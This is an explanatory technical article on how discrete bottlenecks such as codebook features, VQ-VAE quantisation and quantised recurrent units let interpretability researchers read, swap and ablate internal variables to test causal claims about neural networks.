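# Using discrete bottlenecks to test the causal roles of internal variables in neural networks

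## What it means for an internal variable to have a causal role

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Programmers don't write these steps by hand. They result from training, which adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. Interpretability researchers then try to work out what the trained network is computing. Many of their claims are that the network represents some intermediate quantity, such as the current state of a process, and uses it to produce the output. Such a quantity is an internal variable. A discrete bottleneck is a layer for testing these claims, which forces part of the network's activity into a choice from a finite list of learned vectors. An experimenter can see which vector is active, replace it with another and check whether the output changes as predicted.

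### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers, each of which transforms a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the result on. A layer's activation is the vector it produces for a given input, and each number in that vector is the value of one neuron. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work on text cut into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits. At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to each position it can look at and brings back a weighted mix of what it finds there. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a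 time and transform what is already in the stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and the other terms are whatever the attention and MLP blocks have written so far. Because this is a sum, information can travel past any single block without going through it, which will matter a good deal for causal tests.

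A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Everything it retains about the past must be stored in that vector, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier positions. This makes recurrent networks an obvious place to look for state machines, and researchers were extracting finite automata from them in the 1990s.

### Three things "it tracks the state" can mean

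Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built a small test case in which the right internal variable is known. Their process has 100 states, and from each state it moves to one of ten randomly chosen successors, each with probability 0.1. Every state has a two-digit name, and the network receives only the digits. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the walk 42, 95, 12 becomes 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. To predict well, a transformer has to join pairs of digits into states and learn which states can follow which. An ordinary four-layer transformer produced legal transitions about 97% of the time. It seems fair to say that this network tracks the current state, but that claim can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

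Saying that a network represents a state can mean only that the state can be read from its activations. To test this, an experimenter collects activations from many walks, labels each with the true state and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe predicts the right state on new walks, the activation contains the information, but later layers may never use it. A flexible probe can also compute something the network doesn't. If an activation holds a 4 and a 2 separately, the probe can learn to combine them into "42" even if the network never does. Barez and colleagues recommend, as one check, training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

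A stronger claim is that the output depends on the state information. Testing it requires an intervention, which sets an internal variable to a chosen value during a forward pass and recomputes everything after it. An ablation is an intervention that removes the variable or replaces it with an uninformative value, such as an average over many inputs. If the network no longer favours the ten legal successors of 42 after an ablation, then something in the removed material mattered. It may not have been the state, though, since a corrupted activation can ruin predictions for many reasons.

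The strongest claim is that the output depends on the state in the hypothesized way. After the digits 4 and 2, the next token is the first digit of the next state, so if three of the ten successors of 42 begin with a 9, the model should give 9 a probability of 0.3. If we then set the internal state to 17 without changing the input, the predictions should shift to the first digits of 17's successors, in the right proportions, and worse predictions alone would not support the claim.

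The usual tool for this is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines in terms of a base input and a source input. For example, an experimenter runs the network on a source that ends in state 17 and stores the variable's value. They then run it on a base that ends in state 42, replace the variable's value with the stored one, and recompute everything downstream. Roughly, ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and interchange tests whether it is sufficient. Causal abstraction itself is a demanding relation, in which a simpler model predicts the effect of every matched intervention on the network.

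Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, divide the scale more finely, into six levels of claim. The lowest is that some decoder beats a predictor that ignores the activation, and the highest is an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They do not assume that a claim at one level implies those below it, since a later layer may use a feature that no decoder recovers to the accuracy the experimenter required.

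### Brackets: readable, and apparently unused

The gap between readability and use is easiest to see when the relevant variables have exact values. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers (two layers, one attention head in each) on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The basic task had 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten open at once. Every closing bracket must match the most recent opener that is still open, the "stack top". They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions from their openers, and the basic models got 98.2% to 100% of these right.

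They then looked for depth (how many brackets are open), distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree) and the stack top. For depth and distance, they fitted probes to the residual stream after the last layer. They didn't need a probe for the stack top, because at a closing bracket the second layer's head put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opener, compared with 1.3% if attention were spread evenly.

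On held-out strings, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The evidence that distance is decodable is weak, since its probe had an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. The evidence is stronger for depth, especially in four harder versions of the task, where the probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variance.

If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions a probe has found, then $P = UU^\top$ projects an activation $h$ onto those directions, and the ablated activation is $h' = h - Ph$. Ablating depth this way did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions. The distance ablations removed varying numbers of directions, and each had a control that removed equally many random ones. The intervention on the stack top blocked the head from attending to the matching opener, and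 its control blocked a randomly chosen position.

| What the experimenters removed | Change in accuracy | Change for a random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, 2 directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Distance, 8 directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Distance, 16 directions | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| Attention to the matching opener | −0.967 | −0.014 |

(The distance figures come from the basic task at a width of 64 numbers, the attention figures from the harder versions.)

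The ablation result supports the claim that these models do not need their encodings of depth and distance after the last layer, but it does not show that the models never use them. In the paper's appendix, removing probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, reduced attention to the matching opener by 0.78 to 0.89, so the head does use those directions. The ablation most likely came too late to affect this step, because the probes read the stream after the last layer, when the head has already retrieved the bracket it needs. Barez and colleagues give a more general reason for the same caution, which is that a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve a behaviour after an ablation.

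Sharma and colleagues also ran a form of interchange. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then copied in activations from the intact string at the closing position, one stage at a time. Copying after the second layer's attention step always repaired the prediction. As they note, this result is guaranteed, because everything downstream of the restored activation must match the intact run. Copying before that step essentially never repaired the prediction, which indicates that the bracket's type does not reach the closing position until that head moves it there.

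The result mostly held in other tests. In one extra training run, the model solved the bracket task with the first layer's head instead of the second's. In a small test on templated English sentences, where the model had to match a verb to its subject, blocking a single attention link reduced accuracy to chance in three runs out of four. In the fourth, the experimenters had to block both layers. All of these models have two layers, and their tasks can be solved by fetching one token, which may favour sparse attention over computation spread across many directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which studies probes on a language model's activations, also concludes that many heavily weighted features are readouts rather than causes of behaviour.

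### Why ordinary activations resist the test

The results of the bracket experiments depended on which directions the experimenter removed, how many, and at what point in the network. Every experimenter who works with dense, continuous activations has to make choices like these.

One difficulty is that a network may not represent each variable with its own neuron. Each MLP layer in the hundred-state network has 128 neurons, in principle enough for one per state. But to predict the second digit of the next state, the network needs both the current state and the next state's first digit, and this process has 686 such combinations, too many for each to have its own neuron in a layer. When Tamkin and colleagues looked at the tokens that activated single neurons most strongly, they found no consistent pattern.

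The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. Shi and colleagues give close to the smallest possible example, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is on, and −1 means that only the second is. Zero means that both are off or both are on, and the decoder gets the second case wrong. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, both are on in only one of 10,000 cases, so this encoding loses little information. A decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Sharing a number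 also complicates interventions, because an experimenter who sets $h$ to zero to switch off one feature also prevents the network from representing the other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn superposition. As Barez and colleagues stress, it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can also respond to several things without superposition, if each feature has its own perpendicular direction but those directions don't line up with the neurons.

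Tamkin and colleagues observe that no feature in a continuous activation is ever truly off. Each is active to some degree, and weak activity can carry information that matters later. Removing the state from such a vector has no exact meaning. Zero may not be a neutral value, and the average over all hundred states may be a value the network's activations never take.

Adding a variable is no easier than removing one. To push the network towards state 17, an experimenter picks a direction and adds some multiple of it to the activation. If the multiple is too small, the output doesn't change, which is also what would happen if the variable had no causal role. If it is too large, the activation takes a value that never occurs in normal use, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to state 17. Interchange interventions avoid the problem of choosing a strength because they copy a value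 from a real run. But the experimenter must still decide which part of the vector to copy, since copying all of it transfers the digit the network has just read as well as the state.

### Making the variable discrete

A discrete bottleneck removes these choices by changing the network. The experimenter inserts an internal layer with a codebook, which is a finite list of learned vectors called codes. For each incoming activation, the layer finds the most similar code, or the few most similar, and passes on only those.

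Suppose that in the hundred-state network one code is active whenever the process is in state 42, and another whenever it is in state 17. To read the variable, the experimenter checks which code is active. To change it, the experimenter replaces the code for 42 with the code for 17. Each code has a fixed strength, so the experimenter does not have to search for the right magnitude, as steering with an added direction requires. To remove the variable, the experimenter withholds the code, and none of it passes through the layer. A code also has much less room to carry other information unnoticed. One choice from 10,000 codes, the codebook size in one of Tamkin and colleagues' state-machine models, carries at most about 13.3 bits, of which about 6.6 are needed to identify one of a hundred states.

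The operations on codes are exact, but it remains a hypothesis that a given code stands for state 42. The experimenter forms this hypothesis by looking at the inputs that activate the code and tests it by swapping the code. The swap directly changes only the layer where it happens. The residual stream bypasses a codebook placed on an MLP block, and another layer may hold its own copy of the state.

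## How a discrete bottleneck is built, trained and inserted

Engineers developed vector quantisation to compress data. Instead of storing a vector, they stored the index of the most similar entry, or code, in a shared list. Machine-learning researchers later put the same operation inside neural networks, and interpretability researchers have adapted it to test what a network computes. The versions differ in how the quantisation layer picks its codes and in how much of the network's information has to pass through it. Both differences affect what an experimenter can conclude from changing a code.

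### Nearest-neighbour vector quantisation

The standard design comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their model, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), is a kind of autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. An encoder turns an input such as an image into a smaller representation, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. In a VQ-VAE, the encoder's output has to pass through a codebook on the way. If the encoder produces the activation $a$ and the codebook holds the codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$, the layer finds

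$$q = \arg\min_j \|a - c_j\|^2$$

and passes on $c_q$, the code at the smallest distance from $a$. In one experiment the encoder turned a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, and the layer replaced each vector with one of 512 codes. Nine bits identify one code in 512, so the grid takes up about a 43rd of the image's bits. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

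Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The VQ-VAE loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \|\text{sg}[a] - c_q\|^2 + \beta\,\|a - \text{sg}[c_q]\|^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which trains the encoder and the decoder. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", leaves a value unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The middle term, the codebook loss, therefore moves only the chosen code, towards the activation. The last term, the commitment loss, moves only the activation, towards the code. Without this term, the encoder's outputs could keep growing if the codes changed more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values from 0.1 to 2.0. They also mention updating each code with a moving average of the activations that select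 it, instead of using the codebook loss.

A discrete layer doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network uses it. In ordinary variational autoencoders, a powerful decoder often learns to model the data without using the representation, a failure called posterior collapse. Van den Oord and colleagues report that the VQ-VAE avoided this even with such a decoder. In other networks, the experimenter has to check whether later layers use the codes.

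### Passing a gradient through a discrete choice

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter. Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A codebook blocks gradients from reaching the encoder, so the encoder would learn nothing from the decoder's errors. A slight change in the activation usually leaves the same code nearest, so the codebook's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. At the border between two codes, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

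The straight-through estimator solves this by ignoring the quantiser on the way back. Programmers write the layer's output as

$$Q(a) = a + \text{sg}[c_q - a].$$

In the forward pass, the two copies of $a$ cancel and the output is exactly $c_q$. In the backward pass, backpropagation treats the bracketed term as a constant, so the derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is 1 and the encoder receives the gradient that reached the code.

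Take a codebook with four codes, (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (−1,0), and an activation of (2,1). The nearest code is (1,1). Suppose the gradient of the reconstruction error at that code is (0.3, −0.2). The estimator assigns the same gradient to the activation, and if we treat the activation as directly adjustable and take a step of size 1, it moves to (1.7, 1.2). The output is still (1,1), so as long as the decoder doesn't change, the next gradient is the same too. After six steps the activation is at (0.2, 2.2), where the nearest code is (0,1), and only then does the output change. (This leaves out the commitment loss, which would pull the activation back towards its code.)

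The gradient is wrong in a strict sense, because the procedure measures it at the code and applies it at the activation. As *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) puts it, the estimates are biased but the method is effective anyway. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, give an approximation for the size of the error:

$$g_{\text{straight-through}} - g_{\text{continuous}} \approx J^\top H\,(c_q - a).$$

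Here $J$ describes how the encoder's output responds to its parameters, and $H$ describes how quickly the decoder's gradient changes from point to point. The error grows with the distance between the activation and the chosen code.

One could instead use a soft mixture of codes and gradually harden it during training. Van den Oord and colleagues could not get this to work from scratch, because the decoder always learned to invert the mixture, "so that no actual quantisation took place". That would invalidate a causal test, since the layer would look discrete while passing on continuous information. More recent alternatives still select a single code in the forward pass and change only the backward pass. The rotation trick, for example, treats the step from activation to code as a rotation and a rescaling, and sends the gradient back through both.

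### Codebook features

A VQ-VAE learns its encoder, codebook and decoder together. Tamkin and colleagues wanted discrete layers throughout a transformer that already worked. They take a pretrained model, insert codebooks and continue training the whole network on its original task. The result is what they call codebook features. Their layer ranks codes by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths:

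$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}.$$

It then activates the $k$ most similar codes and passes on their sum, $Q(a) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$, where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. With the same four codes and the activation (2,1), the ranking is as follows.

| Code | Cosine similarity to (2,1) | Squared distance from (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.95 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.89 | 2 |
| (0,1) | 0.45 | 4 |
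| (−1,0) | −0.89 | 10 |

With $k = 1$ the output is (1,1). With $k = 2$ it is (1,1) + (1,0) = (2,1), which happens to match the activation exactly. With $k = 3$ the layer also adds (0,1), giving (2,2), a worse match. The layer always gives the chosen codes equal weight, and it doesn't search for the combination that best approximates the activation.

The layer discards an activation's magnitude. An activation of (4,2) points in the same direction as (2,1), so it has the same cosine similarities to the codes and produces the same outputs. The VQ-VAE rule, which selects the nearest code, can treat such vectors differently. For the short activation (0.4, 0.2) it selects (1,0), whereas cosine similarity still selects (1,1). Because the codes have fixed strength, the network can't express a graded quantity, such as how positive a sentence is, by scaling a code up or down. Tamkin and colleagues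 accept this as a fair concern and suggest that a network could use several codes at once, or different codes for different grades. An experimenter studying sentiment would then have to find all of those codes.

(In practice they also apply layer normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales the activation, before the comparison. The example leaves it out.)

The training loss combines the model's original objective with a reconstruction term:

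$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(Q(a), \text{sg}[a]\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The first part is the usual language-model loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to each actual next token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The second is the mean squared error between the codebook's output and its input. Codes are selected by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so without this second term they could grow during training and make it unstable. The stop-gradient keeps the term from altering the activations, which Tamkin and colleagues found important for preserving the network's capabilities. The loss therefore has no counterpart to the VQ-VAE's commitment loss.

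The two designs also train their codes differently. In a VQ-VAE, the reconstruction error doesn't update the codes, which only move toward the activations that select them. In a codebook transformer, the language-model loss updates only the codes chosen on each forward pass. A code can therefore move away from the average of its activations if that helps later layers predict the next token. This seems desirable for causal work, but it also means that the codes and the layers that read them have adapted to each other.

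Most training runs lasted 15,000 steps, with 10,000 codes in each codebook. In all three models that Tamkin and colleagues compared, accuracy was worse when they started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, and when they froze the network and trained only the codebooks. The method works best when the pretrained network is trained along with its codebooks, so the network an experimenter studies differs somewhat from the original.

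### Where the codebooks go

Tamkin and colleagues place codebooks after the attention heads, after the MLP blocks or after both. Each head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before the network projects it into the residual stream. An MLP codebook acts on the block's output just before the network adds it to the stream. With codebooks in both places, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

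$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_i W_{m,i}\,Q(\text{head}_{m,i}) + Q(\text{MLP}_m)\Big),$$

where $W_{m,i}$ is the projection for head $i$ of layer $m$, and each $Q$ has its own codebook.

The residual stream $h_\ell$ remains continuous, which Tamkin and colleagues wanted because an undisturbed stream helps deep networks train. Because no codebook acts on $h_\ell$ directly, replacing a code changes only one term of the sum. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add unquantised vectors to the stream.

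The order of operations within a layer also affects which codes a replacement can change. In the state-machine model, a layer's attention heads and MLP block run in parallel, and both read the stream as it was after the previous layer. Replacing an attention code in layer 2 therefore can't change the layer 2 MLP code at the same token, only codes in later layers. Many other transformers run the MLP block after the attention heads, so the same replacement could change the MLP code in layer 2.

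In the larger language model, codebooks on MLP blocks reduced accuracy more than codebooks on attention heads did, and raising $k$ gave diminishing gains. Tamkin and colleagues therefore split the block's output of 1,024 numbers into 16 chunks of 64 and gave each chunk, or group, its own codebook, a technique known as product quantisation. They also found that a tenfold higher learning rate for the codes made training more stable and raised accuracy by four to five percentage points. But a grouped layer with $k = 64$ has 16 × 64 = 1,024 active codes at every token, which are hard to read and even harder to replace in a controlled way.

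### How much a codebook can pass on

A codebook puts a hard limit on information, and the limit is easy to derive. The layer adds up its chosen codes, so their order makes no difference, and a choice of $k$ codes out of $C$ is one of

$$\binom{C}{k} = \frac{C!}{k!\,(C-k)!}$$

possible sets. Identifying one of them takes $\log_2 \binom{C}{k}$ bits, rounded up. For $k = 8$ and $C = 10{,}000$ there are about $10{,}000^8$ ordered choices, or $2^{106.3}$, and dividing by the $8! \approx 2^{15.3}$ ways to order them leaves $2^{91}$ sets. Tamkin and colleagues give these figures:

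| What the layer passes on | Maximum bits per token |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

The comparison works for a single codebook on an MLP block of the larger language model, whose output has 1,024 numbers, but it understates how much information the attention codebooks can pass on. A layer of that model has 16 heads, each with its own codebook and an output of only 64 numbers (1,024 bits at 16 bits per number). At $k = 8$, the 16 codebooks together can pass on 1,456 bits per token. Grouping raises the limit much further. Sixteen codebooks of 10,000 codes at $k = 64$ could pass on about 8,900 bits, more than twice as much as the 4-bit vector.

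For a causal test, the number of codes active at each token, $k$, matters more than the layer being discrete. Replacing the active code at $k = 1$ replaces everything the component passes on at that token, but replacing one code at $k = 8$ leaves the other seven in place. The eight codes together can carry 91 bits, which is enough for a state, a copy of that state and much more.

### Quantised units in the wires of a recurrent network

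Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, built a bottleneck without a learned list of vectors. They wanted to understand trained recurrent networks that play games. At each step, such a network extracts a feature vector $f_t$ from the screen and combines it with its hidden state $h_t$ to produce the next hidden state. It chooses its actions based on the hidden state.

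Their quantised bottleneck network is a small autoencoder with a rounding step in the middle:

$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

The encoder $E$ compresses a vector into a set of units, the quantiser sets each unit to −1, 0 or +1, and the decoder $D$ expands the result back to the original size. Koul and colleagues chose three levels because a person can read them as negative, zero or positive influence. The discrete object is the whole pattern of units, so two patterns can share most of their values, unlike two codes in a codebook, which are separate entries.

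Getting a unit to settle on 0 takes some care. The usual way to keep a unit between −1 and 1 is the function tanh, but its slope is close to 1 near zero, so small changes in the input quickly push the unit away from the middle. Koul and colleagues used

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

instead. At $x = 0$ the first part has slope 1.5 and the second has slope −1.5, so they cancel and the curve is flat. For large $x$ it approaches 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the range is the same as for tanh. An input of 0.2 gives 0.03 where tanh gives 0.20. If the quantiser rounds to the nearest level, inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 end up at 0, compared with −0.55 to 0.55 for tanh. As in the VQ-VAE, the straight-through estimator carries gradients past the rounding.

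Experimenters first train an ordinary recurrent network. They then run it, record its features and hidden states, and train one autoencoder to reproduce the features and another to reproduce the hidden states. They insert the first autoencoder between the feature extractor and the recurrent block, and the second between the recurrent block's output and its own input at the next step. Because the autoencoders don't reproduce their inputs perfectly, inserting them can change the network's behavior, so the experimenters fine-tune the modified network if necessary. Koul and colleagues trained it to match the original network's full probability distribution over actions, which was much more stable than training it to pick the same action.

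Recurrent networks suit this method better than transformers do, because they have no residual stream to carry information around the bottleneck. With both bottlenecks in place, everything the network remembers from one step to the next has to go through the quantised units. But these units can still let a lot of information through. A unit with three levels can carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the 64 memory units in the smaller of the Atari versions could carry about 101 bits, more than a set of eight codes from a codebook of 10,000. The network may use only a small fraction of the possible patterns, so the experimenter has to run it and count the ones that occur.

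Koul and colleagues could not train networks with quantised memory from scratch to play Atari games well, although ordinary recurrent networks learned them relatively easily. Training order also mattered for the robot controller in *Remember what you did?* (2026). Its recurrent memory passes through a nearest-neighbour codebook, with the straight-through formula and losses of the VQ-VAE, before the part that chooses actions can read it. *Remember what you did?* trains the memory first and keeps it frozen while the action part warms up, because training both together from the start erased long-term information from the memory. The codebook was added because the controller generalised worse with continuous memory, not to aid interpretation. However, the code is the only information about the past that the action part receives, so it is a natural place for a causal test.

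### Unused codes and codebook collapse

A network rarely uses every code in a codebook of 10,000. Tamkin and colleagues counted the codes that were active at least once over 10,240 test sequences in a state-machine model with $k = 1$. The MLP codebooks had 11 active codes in the first layer, 1,027 in the second, 943 in the third and 247 in the fourth. The counts for attention heads ranged from 40 to 3,071. They call the unused codes dead codes. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the spare codes seem to help during training even if the trained network never uses them.

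Dead codes reduce the real capacity of the layer. With 247 codes in use, the last MLP codebook passes on at most 8 bits per token, not 14. The process has 686 combinations of state and next digit, so some must share a code, and an experimenter can't change one of those without changing the others. In interventions, replacement codes should come from the set that ordinary inputs activate. Later layers have had little or no training on dead codes, so the output after substituting one would be weak evidence about the network's normal computation.

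Codebook collapse occurs when most of the codebook goes unused. It can be especially bad in large codebooks, according to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026). In the image experiments of *NSVQ*, a standard model used 1.4% of its 65,536 codes, or roughly 900.

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explains how a code dies. Suppose two images are assigned different codes. Training on the first image moves its code and also changes the encoder, which shifts the activation for the second image. The second image's code stays where it was, because only chosen codes are updated. If the shifted activation is now closer to another code, the old code is no longer chosen for either image. It gets no further updates while the encoder keeps changing, so it may never be chosen again. If this explanation is right, larger batches should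 help, because more codes are updated at each step. Image quality did improve steadily with batch size, but this is indirect support because the test did not count dead codes.

*NSVQ*, from the same group, describes a feedback loop. As codes die, the remaining codes have to represent more distant activations, so the quantisation error grows. This makes the straight-through gradient less accurate, and the encoder drifts more.

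Most remedies are meant to keep the unused codes moving during training. One older method replaces a dead code with an activation from the current batch. SimVQ, from 2024, computes the codebook by applying one learned linear map to fixed vectors, so any update to the map moves every code. *NSVQ* also moves codes that are close to the activation but were not chosen, then freezes the encoder once the commitment loss has stopped falling for ten epochs (passes through the data). The forward pass still uses a single code, so the bottleneck is as tight as before. Reducing the number of dimensions in each code can also work. One model in the *NSVQ* comparison went from using 1.4% of its codes to using 100% when its designers cut the vectors from 128 dimensions to 8.

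Another approach, finite scalar quantisation, has no learned codebook. It rounds each of a few numbers to fixed levels, much as the units of Koul and colleagues do, so it has no learned vectors that can fall behind as the encoder changes. In the comparison, it also used all of its codes, but its images were worse than those of the best codebook methods. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) also found that SimVQ worked better than finite scalar quantisation on data that sensors share under a tight bandwidth limit, and that the standard method collapsed severely.

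Full codebook usage is a weak measure of success, because one code can still take nearly all the assignments. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) and its successor, *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026), describe such a codebook. It scores 1.02 on their measure of evenness, while another codebook with 100% usage scores 10.00. Both papers therefore report usage and evenness together.

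It isn't clear how much of this carries over to interpretability. Researchers who compress images want even usage because it uses the available bits efficiently. In a language model, some features are common and others rare, so code usage should be uneven too. Tamkin and colleagues found that code usage roughly followed a power law in a model trained on children's stories, with a few codes active extremely often and most very rarely, as with words. Training such a codebook towards even usage might split common features across many codes and merge rare ones, which would make code substitution harder.

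It is also unclear whether the quantiser has to be present during training. Lu, Koyun and colleagues ask why one shouldn't train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it and group its activations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. That would take less computation. They suggest that the quantiser may stop the autoencoder from merely copying its input, but they know of no study that has tested this.

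### What the bottleneck costs in speed

Codebooks slow the model down because each one has to compare the activation with all of its codes at every token. The 410-million-parameter language model has 384 attention codebooks, one for each of 16 heads in each of 24 layers. Each codebook holds 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, so together they add about 246 million numbers to the model, and a direct comparison uses all of them for every token. Tamkin and colleagues measured a 34% to 69% slowdown in generation on one A100 graphics processor, with and without FAISS, a library that speeds up similarity searches.

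| Model | Tokens per second without codebooks | With codebooks | With codebooks and FAISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 57.5 | 27.9 | 37.4 |
| 410 million parameters | 14.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

The larger model lost more speed in both conditions. A laboratory running a few thousand interventions can tolerate the lower speed, but a company serving a codebook model to users would need two or three times as much hardware for the same traffic. Tamkin and colleagues expect approximate searches and purpose-built code to reduce the slowdown.

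## What changing a code can and cannot prove

Researchers can change a code exactly, but the result is harder to interpret. The same change in the output can support different claims depending on what replaced the original code, and an unchanged output can have several explanations.

### Ways to change a code

One example is a walk that has just reached state 42 in the hundred-state network with one active code per codebook ($k = 1$).

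| Intervention | What the layer passes on instead | What a successful result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Code substitution | A code that the experimenter has labelled "17" | That code is sufficient to make the network behave as if it were in state 17 |
| Interchange | The code from a real run that ended in state 17 | Whatever the layer normally passes on in state 17 is sufficient for that behaviour |
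| Deletion | Nothing | The network needs this layer's code to predict well |
| Constant code | One fixed code, whatever the input | The network needs the code to vary with the input |
| Random code | Any code that ordinary inputs activate | A baseline for how much damage an arbitrary change does |

Substitution and interchange often insert the same code when $k = 1$, but they require different assumptions. Substitution relies on the label the experimenter gave a code after looking at the inputs that activate it. Interchange only requires a source run that ended in state 17, so it still works if the network uses several codes for that state. When $k = 8$, interchange also copies a set of codes that occurred together in the source run.

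Deleting a code is the usual way to test whether it is necessary, but with $k = 1$, deletion makes the layer pass on a vector of zeros. The later layers never received that vector in training, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing state. Using a constant code instead avoids this problem, but if the constant is the code for 17, the network receives a wrong state on nearly every input rather than no state.

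Accuracy can't distinguish these two situations. A network with no information about the state would pick a legal successor of 42 about 10% of the time, because 10 of the 100 states are legal. A network that acted on state 17 would also score about 10%. It would pick one of 17's ten successors, and because successors are random, each has a 10% chance of also being a successor of 42. To test whether the code carries the hypothesised content, the experimenter has to compare the whole output distribution with the one predicted for state 17. A random code can then serve as a test as well as a baseline, because each code in use should produce its own predictable distribution.

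Even a perfect match on the next token doesn't prove that the code represents the current state. The code might represent only the probabilities of the next digit, which the network could have computed in an earlier layer. Both hypotheses predict the same result for the next token, but their predictions can differ one token later, when the network has to predict the second digit of the next state. That digit depends on which successors of 17 begin with the digit the network has just read.

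### The causal abstraction criterion for a codebook

Causal abstraction turns these comparisons into a single condition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a simple version for an algorithm with one internal variable. The algorithm computes the variable from the input, $v = f(x)$, and the output from both, $y = g(x, v)$. In the hundred-state process, $f$ returns the current state and $g$ returns the probabilities of the next digit. An interchange intervention on the algorithm takes the variable from a source input $x_s$ and everything else from a base input $x_b$:

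$$y_A^{s \to b} = g\big(x_b, f(x_s)\big).$$

For a network with a codebook, let $q(x)$ be the code that the layer selects on input $x$, and let $N(x, c)$ be the network's output on input $x$ when the layer passes on code $c$. The matching intervention is

$$y_N^{s \to b} = N\big(x_b, q(x_s)\big).$$

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if $y_N^{s \to b} = y_A^{s \to b}$ for every pair of inputs. This includes pairs in which the base and source are identical, so the network and the algorithm must also agree when nobody intervenes.

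With a codebook, we can rewrite the condition as a statement about labels. Let $\tau$ be a table that assigns a state to every code in use, so that $\tau(q(x)) = f(x)$. The criterion then becomes

$$N(x, c) = g\big(x, \tau(c)\big) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every code } c \text{ in use.}$$

Whatever the input, inserting a code labelled 17 must produce the output that the algorithm gives for state 17. If two states share a code, no table can match each code to a single state, and the original criterion can hold only if the algorithm gives the same output for both states.

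This condition covers only values that some real input produces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such interventions input-restricted and contrast them with a stronger notion of abstraction, which allows any intervention on the algorithm. The restriction excludes almost all conceivable values of a continuous activation, because no input produces them. With a single codebook and $k = 1$, it excludes only the dead codes.

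Trained networks rarely meet the criterion exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability work on large models as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source input pairs on which the network's top answer matches the algorithm's. This score is too coarse for the hundred-state process, where several digits may be equally likely and the top answer is close to arbitrary. The distance between the network's and the algorithm's output distributions is more informative.

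*Causal Abstraction* treats activation patching, concept erasure and activation steering as cases of one framework. Changing a code also fits this framework, so codes do not need a separate theory of intervention.

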